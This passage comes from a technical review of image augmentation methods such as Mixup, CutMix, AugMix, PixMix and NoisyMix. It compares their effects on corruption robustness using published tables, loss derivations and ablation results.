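Lowering the contrast of a photograph moves every pixel x towards the photograph's average brightness m. If the new contrast is a fraction s of the old, each pixel becomes

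m + s(x − m) = sx + (1 − s)m

This is Mixup's formula with λ = s and a plain grey picture as the second image. Mixup uses a photograph as the second image, but the blend still usually has lower contrast than the photographs it combines. In the four-pixel example at the start, the dog picture's values run from 40 to 200, a range of 160. Reducing the contrast to 75% would narrow the range to 120, and Mixup with the cat picture at λ = 0.75 narrowed it to 100.

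Frost in ImageNet-C resembles Mixup even more closely, because it is a weighted sum of the photograph and a picture of ice crystals. Fog lays a pale, cloud-like pattern over the whole picture, and snow adds a layer of bright flakes. In all three, the network has to recognise an object through an overlaid image, as it does when trained with Mixup. Noise is also an overlay, though one without recognisable shapes, which fits the FMix paper's explanation of Mixup's robustness to it.

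Blur and elastic transformation alter an image without adding a second one. AugMix trains the network on images blended with displaced copies of themselves, which Mixup never does. In the 2021 comparison, AugMix's advantage over Mixup was largest on blur.

Mixup's results on ImageNet-C-bar are mostly consistent with this. Its largest gains were on plasma noise (nine points), single-frequency noise (eight) and brown noise (seven), all of which spread a pattern over the whole image. It gained four points on caustic refraction, which warps the image. Blue-noise samples fit less well, because they also add something to the image but Mixup gained only four points on them.

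With α = 0.2, most Mixup images are close to one of the two originals, whereas many test images have severe frost or very low contrast. This mismatch is less of a difficulty than it might seem, because about a third of the blends give the weaker image at least 10% of the weight, and the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur suggests that a network can learn from a small share of relevant examples.

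All of this is an inference from the pattern of errors and from how the corruptions work. A direct test would be fairly easy, because blending with a given partner at a given λ is a transform, so its MSD to each corruption can be measured. If the explanation is right, Mixup's MSD should be low for frost and contrast and high for glass blur. One result already counts against the explanation, since Mixup's gain on blur was nearly as large as its gain on noise in the experiment by Chun and colleagues. Mixup's resemblance to overlays does not predict this.

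Resemblance may also help explain why Yin and colleagues' network got worse on fog after training on noise with the spectrum of fog. Such noise looks nothing like fog and could affect the network's features quite differently. Mixup's images look more like foggy ones, and Mixup lowered the error on fog.

### CutMix and hidden regions

CutMix pastes part of one photograph over another, so the corruption it most resembles is occlusion, where an object hides part of the scene. Chun and colleagues tested occlusion by placing a black square over the centre of each test image, covering a quarter of its area. The table gives errors in percent.

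| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, black centre | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, black centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.68 | 46.01 | 16.45 | 72.19 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 44.20 | 15.63 | 56.80 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 30.09 | 14.23 | 32.16 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 29.72 | 16.53 | 27.00 |

On ImageNet, the black square raised error by 22.3 points for the standard network but only 8.5 for the CutMix network. CutMix beat standard training by 16 points on these pictures, and about two of those points come from its better clean accuracy. Cutout trains on images with blank squares, which are the closest to the test images, and as expected if resemblance helps, it did slightly better than CutMix on ImageNet and clearly better on CIFAR-100.

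CutMix's poor results on ImageNet-C then look less like a general lack of robustness, because CutMix prepares a network for missing regions, and noise, blur and fog don't remove any. Its only large gain on ImageNet-C-bar was on the checkerboard corruption, which covers parts of the image. Error there fell from 55% to 47%. This is weaker evidence than the black square result, because Mixup and AugMix had almost the same error on the checkerboard.

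An experiment with Gaussian noise shows how specific such protection can be. On CIFAR-100, Chun and colleagues compared networks trained on blank squares with networks trained on noisy images:

| Training | Clean error (%) | Black centre (%) | Noise corruptions (%) | Blur corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.45 | 72.19 | 74.62 | 46.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 73.23 | 54.63 | 48.42 |
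| Cutout | 16.53 | 27.00 | 89.77 | 51.40 |

Each kind of training greatly improved performance on the corruptions it resembled and reduced performance on the others. The gain from noise training is partly expected, because Gaussian noise is one of the three noise corruptions in the test.

Mixup is the exception in the occlusion results. Although it does not hide any part of an image, it lowered the error on images with a blacked-out centre by 15 points on CIFAR-100, compared with under two on ImageNet. Resemblance does not obviously explain the CIFAR-100 gain, unless heavy blending counts as mild occlusion because it makes part of an object hard to see.

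## Mixed labels and preserved labels

The methods also differ in the predictions they train a network to give. Mixup and CutMix train it to change its prediction in proportion to how much of a second photograph is mixed in. AugMix trains it to give the same prediction for a photograph and its altered copies. Corruption robustness means giving the same answer when noise or fog alters a photograph. On this account, AugMix does best because it is the only one of the three that trains for robustness directly.

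The evidence supports only a small part of this explanation. Some networks trained without a consistency loss are more robust than AugMix networks. Keeping the original label at 100% probability does not guarantee a gain. Soft labels, which spread some probability over other categories, help modestly on ImageNet and unreliably on CIFAR-100.

### The two training objectives

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the network gives to category y on image x. For a Mixup or CutMix image x̃, made from images with labels y₁ and y₂, the loss is

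−λ ln p(y₁ | x̃) − (1 − λ) ln p(y₂ | x̃)

For AugMix, with an original image x of category y and two blends x′ and x″, the loss is

−ln p(y | x) + w × JS[p(x), p(x′), p(x″)]

where p(x) is the whole list of probabilities for image x, w is a fixed weight and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The Mixup loss is smallest when the network assigns probability λ to the first category and 1 − λ to the second. The table compares this loss with the loss for a label of 100% dog when the image is a blend of 75% dog and 25% cat.

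| Prediction for the blend | Loss with mixed label | Loss with preserved label |
|---|---|---|
| 75% dog, 25% cat | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 90% dog, 10% cat | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 99% dog, 1% cat | 1.16 | 0.01 |

When a dog image is mixed with a cat image, the mixed-label loss rises and the preserved-label loss falls as the network becomes more confident that the picture shows a dog. If the second image were a layer of frost instead of a cat, the correct label would be 100% dog, so the preserved label matches the one used in a corruption test.

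The consistency term in AugMix involves no label. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for the three versions of a dog picture:

| Version | Dog | Cat | Fox | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| First blend | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| Second blend | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.115 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

The last column is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For the original it is

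0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.230 − 0.069 − 0.069 = 0.092

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the three values, about 0.086. Its maximum here would be ln 3, about 1.10, reached if the network were certain of a different category for each version. The ordinary loss on the original adds −ln 0.8, or 0.223.

If the network wrongly gave 100% to "cat" on all three versions, the divergence would be zero because the predictions agree, and only the ordinary loss on the original would correct the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with two blends worked better than comparing it with one, and that adding a third helped little.

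### Stability under gradual changes

CIFAR-10-P is a more direct test than CIFAR-10-C of whether a network's predictions stay the same when an image is altered. It consists of short videos in which a test picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by growing brighter. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the network's predictions differ. Across four networks, Hendrycks and colleagues measured average flip probabilities of 4.3% with standard training, 3.6% with Mixup, 5.2% with CutMix and 1.6% with AugMix.

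The ranking is the same as on CIFAR-10-C, and AugMix leads, as expected from its objective. But on all four networks, Mixup made predictions steadier while CutMix made them less steady. The label rule cannot explain that difference, because both methods use the same kind of label. Stability also has limits as a goal, since adversarial training had a flip probability of only 2.2% but higher error than Mixup on both clean and corrupted pictures.

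The size of AugMix's effect on ImageNet is less certain. In the AugMix paper, the method lowered the equivalent score, which divides flip probabilities by AlexNet's, from 57.2 to 37.4. *IPMix* reports scores of 57.7 for standard training, 54.6 for Mixup, 58.1 for CutMix and 52.3 for AugMix.

Mixup may make predictions more stable by making them change gradually between training images. An ordinary network can switch suddenly from "dog" to "cat" anywhere between a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, possibly very close to the dog. Mixup trains the network to favour "dog" until the halfway point. Zhang and colleagues found that a Mixup network's output reacted less strongly to small changes in the input than an ordinary network's did, but they measured this only at blends of training images. A blurred photograph, for example, is not such a blend.

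### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens the label but leaves the image alone, so it isolates the effect of soft labels. Chun and colleagues spread 10% of the label evenly over all categories, which on ImageNet leaves 90.01% on the true category and 0.01% on each of the other 999. The table gives errors without and with label smoothing for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100.

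| Training | ImageNet clean error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | CIFAR-100 clean error (%) | CIFAR-100 corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.68 → 22.31 | 77.55 → 74.44 | 16.45 → 16.73 | 45.11 → 46.50 |
| Mixup | 22.58 → 22.41 | 71.88 → 69.14 | 15.63 → 15.91 | 42.81 → 42.20 |
| CutMix | 21.60 → 21.87 | 78.29 → 76.55 | 14.23 → 15.55 | 49.83 → 51.01 |
| Cutout | 22.93 → 22.02 | 78.01 → 76.54 | 16.53 → 15.61 | 51.65 → 48.74 |
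| ShakeDrop | 22.03 → 21.92 | 74.87 → 73.10 | 15.08 → 15.05 | 44.37 → 43.74 |
| CutMix with ShakeDrop | 21.60 → 21.90 | 74.69 → 76.14 | 13.81 → 13.83 | 43.36 → 44.99 |
| Mixup with ShakeDrop | – | – | 14.91 → 14.79 | 40.60 → 40.32 |
| Cutout with ShakeDrop | – | – | 15.91 → 13.49 | 50.00 → 43.86 |

On ImageNet, label smoothing lowered mCE in five of the six cases. With standard training, mCE fell by 3.11 points, but clean error also fell by 1.37 points. A 1.37-point fall in error on every corruption would lower mCE by 1.5 to 2.4 points, so the gain in robustness itself was small, at roughly 0.7 to 1.6 points.

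On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered corrupted error in five cases and raised it in three, including a 1.39-point increase with standard training. Mixup lowered the same network's corrupted error by 2.30 points, so soft labels cannot explain Mixup's gain there.

The ImageNet results by family show how similar Mixup's gain is to label smoothing's. The table lists the change in CE from standard training, and negative numbers mean fewer errors.

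| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −1.50 | −4.33 | −3.27 | −2.91 | −3.11 |
| Mixup | −5.49 | −5.14 | −6.16 | −5.82 | −5.67 |
| Mixup with label smoothing | −13.22 | −3.68 | −11.62 | −6.30 | −8.41 |

On blur, Mixup did only 0.8 points better than label smoothing, so soft labels might account for most of its gain there, but on noise it did 4.0 points better. If Mixup worked only by softening labels, adding label smoothing should help little, yet combining the two gave a fall of 8.41 points, close to the sum of their separate falls, 8.78. However, the combination did much better than the sum on noise and much worse on blur, which is hard to explain and may partly reflect variation between training runs.

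CutMix's labels are as soft as Mixup's, but its mCE did not improve. A network trained with label smoothing alone is arguably a fairer baseline for CutMix than a standard one, because both have soft labels. CutMix's mCE was 3.85 points higher than that baseline's, despite a lower clean error, and it was still 2.1 points higher when both networks used label smoothing. The soft labels may have helped a little on ImageNet while the pasted images did harm, leaving mCE where it was.

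Soft labels have a clearer effect on adversarial changes. Chun and colleagues altered each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels in the direction that raised the network's loss. On ImageNet, the error on these images was 91.85% with standard training, 73.60% with label smoothing, 75.60% with Mixup and 69.04% with CutMix. CutMix resisted this attack best but did worst on ImageNet-C, so any protection soft labels give against tiny, targeted changes does not carry over to noise and fog.

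### Mixup as training with preserved labels

Training with mixed labels and training with preserved labels differ less than the two objectives suggest. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) proved that Mixup has the same expected loss as a method that moves each image towards another image and keeps the original label.

The proof starts from the fact that the loss is linear in the label. The loss for a label of 75% dog and 25% cat is 0.75 times the loss for "dog" plus 0.25 times the loss for "cat". If the network predicts 90% dog and 10% cat, that is

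0.75 × 0.105 + 0.25 × 2.303 = 0.65

as in the table above. Labelling the same blend "dog" three times out of four and "cat" once gives the same average. The argument uses only the form of the loss, so this step holds for CutMix as well.

Every pair of images can occur in either order, so the average over all pairs simplifies further. If Mixup draws λ with probability density P(λ), the equivalent method keeps one image's label and draws that image's weight s with density

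s × [P(s) + P(1 − s)]

When λ is uniform, this density is 2s. The labelled image then has an average weight of two thirds, and in a quarter of cases it supplies the whole label despite having less than half the weight. With α = 0.2, this happens in about one case in ten.

Mixup is therefore equivalent, on average, to a label-preserving method that sometimes uses the label of the fainter image. The network cannot learn to ignore the second image, because that image supplies the label in some draws. This conflict never occurs in AugMix and PixMix, because the material they blend into an image has no competing label. So the methods differ in what they blend and in what proportions, as well as in how they assign the label.

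The equivalence holds on average over many draws. Archambault and colleagues argue that the two methods should reach nearly the same solution after long training, but they do not prove it. They also describe Untied Mixup, in which the label weight can be any function of the image weight, and report that some versions do better than ordinary Mixup.

### Changing the label rule

RobustMix, a variant of Mixup that favours low frequencies, gives the clearest evidence that label weights affect corruption robustness. Two versions that differed only in those weights had mCEs 6.5 points apart. Both versions mixed their labels, so the gain came from better proportions.

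CutMix sets its label by area, so a patch from a heron photograph that covers a quarter of the image makes the label 25% "heron", even if the patch shows only empty sky. SaliencyMix takes the patch from around the most prominent part of the second photograph, so the label more often matches something visible. In *IPMix*, a Wide ResNet trained with SaliencyMix had an error of 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C, against 48.6% with CutMix and 44.2% with Mixup, while clean error was about the same for all three.

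If this figure is right, a method can mix labels and still gain about ten points over CutMix. But two values are almost certainly swapped elsewhere in the same table, which lists a corrupted error of 96.3% and an adversarial error of 35.4% for TrivialAugment. SaliencyMix also changes which pixels the network receives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing labels.

*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) keeps the label at 100% and uses the ordinary loss. It finds prominent regions of a photograph, has a generative model edit them in advance, blends in a fractal and puts the result back into the same photograph. A separate classifier checks that each edit still shows the right category.

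One study tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, and on photographs in which another image replaces part of the picture. *GuidedMixup* (2023) describes a similar test. The columns are headed "ImageNet-C", but they are not the usual 15 corruptions, and the noise must be far milder, since the standard network misclassified only 29% of the noisy photographs.

| Training | Error with Gaussian noise (%) | Error with part of the image replaced (%) |
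|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.12 | 41.73 |
| Mixup | 26.29 | 39.41 |
| CutMix | 27.11 | 46.20 |
| AugMix | 25.74 | 38.68 |
| InstructMixup | 23.64 | 37.72 |

CutMix did 4.5 points worse than standard training on photographs with a replaced region, although these resemble its own training images. This would make sense if its labels train the network to respond to the inserted picture, which it must ignore to do well on this test. The result is the clearest sign here that mixed labels can do harm, though it comes from one kind of test.

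InstructMixup's lead over AugMix is weak evidence about the effect of preserving labels, because the full method also applies Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix (which shrinks one photograph and pastes it into another) at random during training. Islam and colleagues measured each component's contribution only on clean CIFAR-100 images. A more useful experiment would train on Mixup images, label each one entirely with the class of the more heavily weighted photograph, and measure accuracy on all 15 corruptions. According to Archambault and colleagues' argument, this would remove the cases in which the fainter photograph supplies the label.

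### Label-preserving mixing without a consistency loss

PixMix keeps the label, has no consistency loss and is more robust than AugMix, so a consistency loss is not necessary for robustness. Even in AugMix, the consistency loss accounted for only a small part of the gain on CIFAR-10-C.

*IPMix* extends PixMix. It builds several chains of alterations, as AugMix does, but a step in a chain can also blend a fractal into the whole image or a patch of it. The fractal has no label, so the image keeps its own label. The experiments covered four networks trained on CIFAR-100, with three runs each, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 180 epochs.

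| Training | Label | CIFAR-100 clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Preserved | 21.1 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| Mixup | Mixed | 20.0 | 45.9 | 76.5 |
| CutMix | Mixed | 19.7 | 50.5 | 77.2 |
| Cutout | Preserved | 20.1 | 50.2 | 73.1 |
| AugMix | Preserved | 20.8 | 33.4 | 68.5 |
| PixMix | Preserved | 20.1 | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| IPMix | Preserved | 19.2 | 28.3 | 63.0 |

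AugMix, PixMix and IPMix, the three most robust methods, all preserve the label. Cutout does too, but it did no better than standard training on CIFAR-100-C, so preserving the label is not enough by itself to improve robustness. The three methods also alter the content of the image in many ways, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those changes from the effect of preserving the label.

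AugMix's lead over Mixup on ImageNet is 8.0 points here, much larger than in the comparisons described earlier. Chun and colleagues found Mixup about six points better than Cutout, so the mCEs of those two methods may be swapped here. If so, Mixup's gain over standard training would be 5.5 points, the same as in *PixMix*, and AugMix's lead over Mixup would be 4.6 points.

Pasting patches can improve corruption robustness when the patches come from fractals and the image keeps its original label. Removing the patch operations from IPMix raised its CIFAR-100-C error from 28.6% to 30.0% on a Wide ResNet and its ImageNet mCE from 63.0 to 65.1. Removing whole-image blending or ordinary transformations such as rotation raised the CIFAR-100-C error more, to 33% and 34% respectively.

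Mixed labels can also work well if the images are varied enough. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) mixes the most informative regions of two images, along with their labels. A Wide ResNet trained with Puzzle Mix on pairs of AugMix images, without the consistency loss, had 3.95 points lower error on clean CIFAR-100 and 2.31 points lower error on CIFAR-100-C than one trained with full AugMix. Training also took less computation, because the consistency loss requires the network to process three versions of every image. The clean gain may not be dependable, since *GuidedMixup* reports that combining Puzzle Mix with AugMix improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

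## Combining image mixing with other augmentations

Combining methods can show whether CutMix and Mixup damage corruption robustness or just fail to add it. A network trained with AugMix or PixMix already has a lot of corruption robustness. Adding CutMix to that training should raise the error on corrupted images if CutMix damages robustness, and barely change it if CutMix only fails to help.

Stacking augmentations can make a network underfit, which raises its error on both clean and corrupted images. A rise in corrupted error is therefore evidence of damaged robustness only if the clean error rises by less.

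### CutMix with ShakeDrop

In tests by Chun and colleagues, adding ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network instead of the images, lowered CutMix's mCE on ImageNet from 78.29 to 74.69. ShakeDrop alone reached 74.87, so CutMix contributed little to the combined result.

The same experiments measured the effect of each image method on a standard network and on one that already had ShakeDrop. A negative number means fewer errors.

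| Method added | Test | Change without ShakeDrop | Change with ShakeDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | ImageNet-C (mCE) | +0.74 | −0.18 |
| CutMix | CIFAR-100, corrupted error | +4.72 | −1.01 |
| Mixup | CIFAR-100, corrupted error | −2.30 | −3.77 |
| Cutout | CIFAR-100, corrupted error | +6.54 | +5.63 |

CutMix reduced corruption robustness on CIFAR-100 without ShakeDrop but improved it by one point with ShakeDrop. Clean error fell by 1.3 points in the same comparison, so the robustness gain reflects only better overall accuracy. Most of the harm from Cutout, which also leaves a rectangular border in the image, remained with ShakeDrop, so the border alone does not determine whether a method reduces robustness.

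The result for CutMix is also fragile. When training also used label smoothing, adding CutMix to ShakeDrop raised ImageNet mCE by 3.0 points and left clean error unchanged. This loss of robustness looks real, although there is only one figure for each method.

### CutMix with PixMix

PixMix is a harder test than ShakeDrop because it is far more robust, so combining it with another method could reduce robustness more. *PixMix* includes a version with CutMix on CIFAR-100. The table gives errors in percent, with the two rows without PixMix for comparison.

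| Training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 36.7 |
| PixMix with CutMix | 19.9 | 30.9 | 35.5 |

CutMix changed each of the three errors in the same direction with and without PixMix, but with PixMix the changes on clean images and the standard corruptions were less than half as large. The 0.4-point increase in error on CIFAR-100-C is smaller than the differences from changing PixMix's own settings. CutMix reduced error by 1.2 points on the corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones.

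This suggests that CutMix fails to add robustness rather than destroying it. It is also evidence against a strong form of the label explanation. PixMix keeps the label at 100%, and adding CutMix brings back mixed labels, yet the network lost almost no robustness. The gain on the dissimilar corruptions fits the resemblance explanation, in which CutMix helps or hurts depending on which corruptions the test contains.

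### StackMix with AugMix

*StackMix* (Chen, Sinha and Kyrillidis, 2020) joins two whole photographs into one larger input and gives each one's label half the weight. At test time, the network receives two copies of the same photograph. Like CutMix, StackMix mixes labels without changing pixel values, but it doesn't cover any part of either photograph.

Chen and colleagues added StackMix to AugMix on a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100, clean error fell from 23.37% to 21.81%, and error on corrupted images fell from 36.14% to 35.46%. On CIFAR-10, error on corrupted images fell from 11.7% to about 11.4%. The combination did better than AugMix alone on 10 of the 15 corruptions for CIFAR-100 and on 11 for CIFAR-10.

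On CIFAR-100, clean error fell by 1.6 points and corrupted error by only 0.7, so the gap between them grew slightly, from 12.8 to 13.7 points. Chen and colleagues see no gain in robustness beyond what carries over from clean accuracy. StackMix's larger input may also account for part of its benefit. On ImageNet, a control network trained on inputs made of two copies of the same image had almost the same clean error as StackMix (23.28% against 23.26%), though on CIFAR-100 the control gained little. The robustness experiments did not include this control.

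On CIFAR-100, results got worse on five corruptions, by 0.6 to 2.8 points: Gaussian noise, shot noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. All five disturb fine detail, so under the frequency explanation, a method that preserves fine detail should do badly on them. But impulse noise also disturbs fine detail, and results on it improved by 3.7 points, more than on any other corruption.

### Mixup with AugMix

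Mixup gives the opposite result to CutMix. On its own it made a Wide ResNet more robust, but when Hendrycks and colleagues added it to AugMix, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. Higher error in a combination is therefore not enough to show that the added method is harmful in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues report the result in one sentence and don't give the clean error, so it is hard to tell whether the cause is manifold intrusion, as they suggest, or underfitting. Underfitting is plausible because the network was small, with about 2.3 million parameters, and they trained it for only 100 epochs on images that were already heavily altered.

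Chen and colleagues found that applying both Mixup and CutMix to the same images can greatly increase clean error. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with α = 1. Clean error was 24.10% with ordinary training, 23.28% with Mixup and 23.48% with CutMix, but 35.70% with Mixup followed by CutMix and 33.99% with the reverse order. This is presumably one reason why recipes such as DeiT's choose one of the two at random for each step.

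A third possibility is that AugMix's consistency loss conflicts with Mixup's mixed labels. If the loss compares a clean image of a dog with a blend of dog and cat, it pushes the network toward the same prediction for both, while the labels push it toward different predictions. Whether this happened depends on how the two methods were combined, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe.

### How NoisyMix combines them

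*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) avoids that conflict by comparing blends only with other blends. It mixes both images and hidden features, which are the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from an image. Hidden features are mixed the same way as pixels. The method also adds noise and keeps AugMix's altered copies and consistency loss.

1. Take two training images with their labels, and use AugMix's procedure to make altered copies of each.
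2. Mix the two originals with weight λ, either at the input or in a hidden layer, and add noise to the result. Mix the labels in the same proportion.
3. Mix the altered copies of the two images with the same λ, and add noise to them as well.
4. Apply the ordinary loss to the mixed originals and their mixed label.
5. Apply the consistency loss to the predictions for the mixed originals and the mixed altered copies.

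The noisy mixture of x₁ and x₂ is

(1 + σ₁ξ₁) × [λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂] + σ₂ξ₂

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random numbers drawn separately for each value, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the strength of the noise. The first kind of noise scales with the value it disturbs, and the second does not.

In the dog and cat example from the start, the top left pixels are 200 and 40, and with λ = 0.75 they mix to 160. If multiplicative noise adds 5% and additive noise then subtracts 3, the network receives 165. If AugMix had first changed the dog's pixel to 175 and the cat's to 60, the altered copies would mix to about 146 before noise. Both mixtures are 75% dog and 25% cat, so a network that predicts those shares for both minimizes the loss on the mixed label and the consistency loss.

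Erichson and colleagues also prove that, for light mixing and weak noise, the training loss is an upper bound on a sum that includes the loss under the worst small change to each image. Lowering the training loss therefore limits the harm that small changes can do. Severe fog is a large change, so the experiments are better evidence for corruption robustness than the proof.

### NoisyMix on ImageNet-C

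Because NoisyMix trains on noise, Erichson and colleagues also report results without the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table shows their ResNet-50 accuracies converted to error rates, in percent. The last column is calculated from the two before it and is accurate to about half a percentage point.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | 3 noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
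| Standard | 23.9 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 73.2 |
| CutMix | 21.4 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 67.4 |
| Mixup | 22.5 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| NoisyMix | 22.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.1 |

NoisyMix beat AugMix by 4.0 points over all the corruptions, but by only 1.9 points when the noise corruptions are left out. On the three noise corruptions alone it led by about 12 points, which accounts for roughly 60% of its total lead. The 1.9-point lead is a fairer measure of what the combination adds, but it is still rough because Erichson and colleagues downloaded the competing networks instead of training them all in the same way.

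NoisyMix also had higher accuracy than AugMix (45.7% compared with 41.0%) on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ImageNet-R doesn't add artificial noise to its images, so the benefit of NoisyMix is not limited to noisy images.

### Taking NoisyMix apart

To measure what mixing contributes, which the ImageNet figures do not show, Erichson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different combinations of the parts. The table gives errors in percent.

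| Altered copies | Feature mixing | Noise | Consistency loss | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | 21.0 | 52.6 |
| – | – | yes | – | 20.9 | 50.5 |
| – | yes | – | – | 18.2 | 46.8 |
| – | yes | yes | – | 19.8 | 41.3 |
| yes | – | – | – | 20.9 | 36.0 |
| yes | – | – | yes | 19.5 | 33.1 |
| yes | – | yes | yes | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | – | 19.6 | 31.4 |
| yes | yes | – | yes | 17.9 | 30.7 |
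| yes | yes | yes | yes | 18.7 | 28.1 |

Removing the mixing from the full method raised the error on corrupted images by 5.2 points, removing the consistency loss raised it by 3.3, and removing the noise raised it by 2.6. The altered copies matter most, lowering the error by 16.6 points on their own, about two thirds of the full method's reduction. This again supports the diversity explanation.

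Mixing clearly added robustness to an AugMix-like method here. Without noise, mixing lowered corrupted error by 2.4 points and clean error by 1.6, so most of the gain could come from better overall accuracy. With noise, it lowered corrupted error by 5.2 points and clean error by only 0.4, so the gain was mostly in robustness.

Once the other two parts were present, noise made almost no difference without mixing (33.1% against 33.3%), but it helped with mixing. The overlap between noise training and the test cannot fully explain this benefit, because the overlap exists with or without mixing. It is unclear why the benefit depends on combining the two. One guess is that mixing trains the network to recognise an object under unrelated detail, and noise adds more kinds of detail.

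The method also improved on AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, where Hendrycks and colleagues had found that adding Mixup made results worse. Averaged over five runs, the error fell from 11.2% to 8.8% with a ResNet-18 and from 9.8% to 8.2% with a Wide ResNet. Clean error rose by 0.2 points with both networks. Combining AugMix with blended photographs therefore need not cause manifold intrusion, though mixing hidden features may cause less of it than mixing pixels.

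With the Wide ResNet, CutMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.1% to 28.4% but lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C from 52.6% to 51.5%. The ranges of the five runs with and without CutMix did not overlap on either dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

### Style transfer and synthetic images

Style transfer, the technique behind Stylized-ImageNet, changes a photograph's colours and textures but keeps the outlines of the objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues added Stylized-ImageNet to AugMix's training, mCE fell from 68.4 to 64.9 but clean error rose from 22.4% to 25.2%, roughly the reverse of CutMix's effect. This result fits the frequency explanation, since a network cannot rely on fine texture if training keeps replacing it, but the colour changes and added variety may also have contributed.

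Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, build on this with a million images from a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures from noise). They apply style transfer to some of the real and synthetic images and use TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image. For the style transfer, a pretrained network turns the photograph and a painting into features, and each channel of the photograph's features takes on the painting's mean and spread:

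new value = σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here c is a feature of the photograph, s stands for the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel. If the photograph's channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the painting's has mean 10 and standard deviation 3, a value of 6 becomes 3 × (6 − 4)/2 + 10 = 13. A second network then turns the features back into a picture.

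Siedel and colleagues added other techniques to this pipeline. The table shows the changes in clean and corrupted error, in that order, in percentage points. TinyImageNet has 200 categories and 64×64-pixel images. Random erasing, like Cutout, removes a random rectangle from the image. The noise they added was of types that the tests do not include.

| Added to the pipeline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
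|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | +0.53 / +0.54 | +1.53 / +2.49 | +2.74 / +2.68 |
| Consistency loss | +0.25 / −0.23 | +0.33 / +0.76 | −0.27 / +2.94 |
| Random erasing and noise | +0.21 / −1.03 | +0.48 / −2.23 | +1.27 / +0.76 |

Adding Mixup and CutMix made the network worse on every test. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, clean and corrupted error rose by nearly the same amount, which suggests underfitting rather than a loss of robustness. Siedel and colleagues observe that their pipeline already removes nearly all overfitting. Mixup and CutMix exist largely to prevent overfitting, so they had little to add but still made the images harder to learn from. All the networks were trained with label smoothing, so the labels were already soft before any mixing.

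Corrupted error rose more than clean error only on CIFAR-100, by about one point. This is weak evidence of harm because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs, and their figures for another addition on CIFAR-100 differ by 0.7 points between two tables. They also added Mixup and CutMix together, so the experiment cannot isolate any harm from CutMix alone. The consistency loss did not help much either.

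Without the pipeline, the pair looks much better. The table gives errors in percent for the same Wide ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.6 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 17.8 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 31.7 | 69.7 | 61.8 |
| AugMix | 21.2 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
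| TrivialAugment | 18.2 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 32.0 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| TrivialAugment with noisy feature mixing | 17.7 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 30.1 | 60.0 | 59.6 |

Mixup and CutMix lowered error on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points on clean images and 4.9 points on the usual corruptions, so they improved accuracy but added hardly any robustness. On the dissimilar corruptions, they lowered error by 11.4 points, matching AugMix. On TinyImageNet, they did four points better than AugMix on the dissimilar corruptions and six points worse on the usual ones. The resemblance between AugMix's augmentations and the usual corruptions explains this pattern better than the idea that AugMix makes networks more robust to everything.

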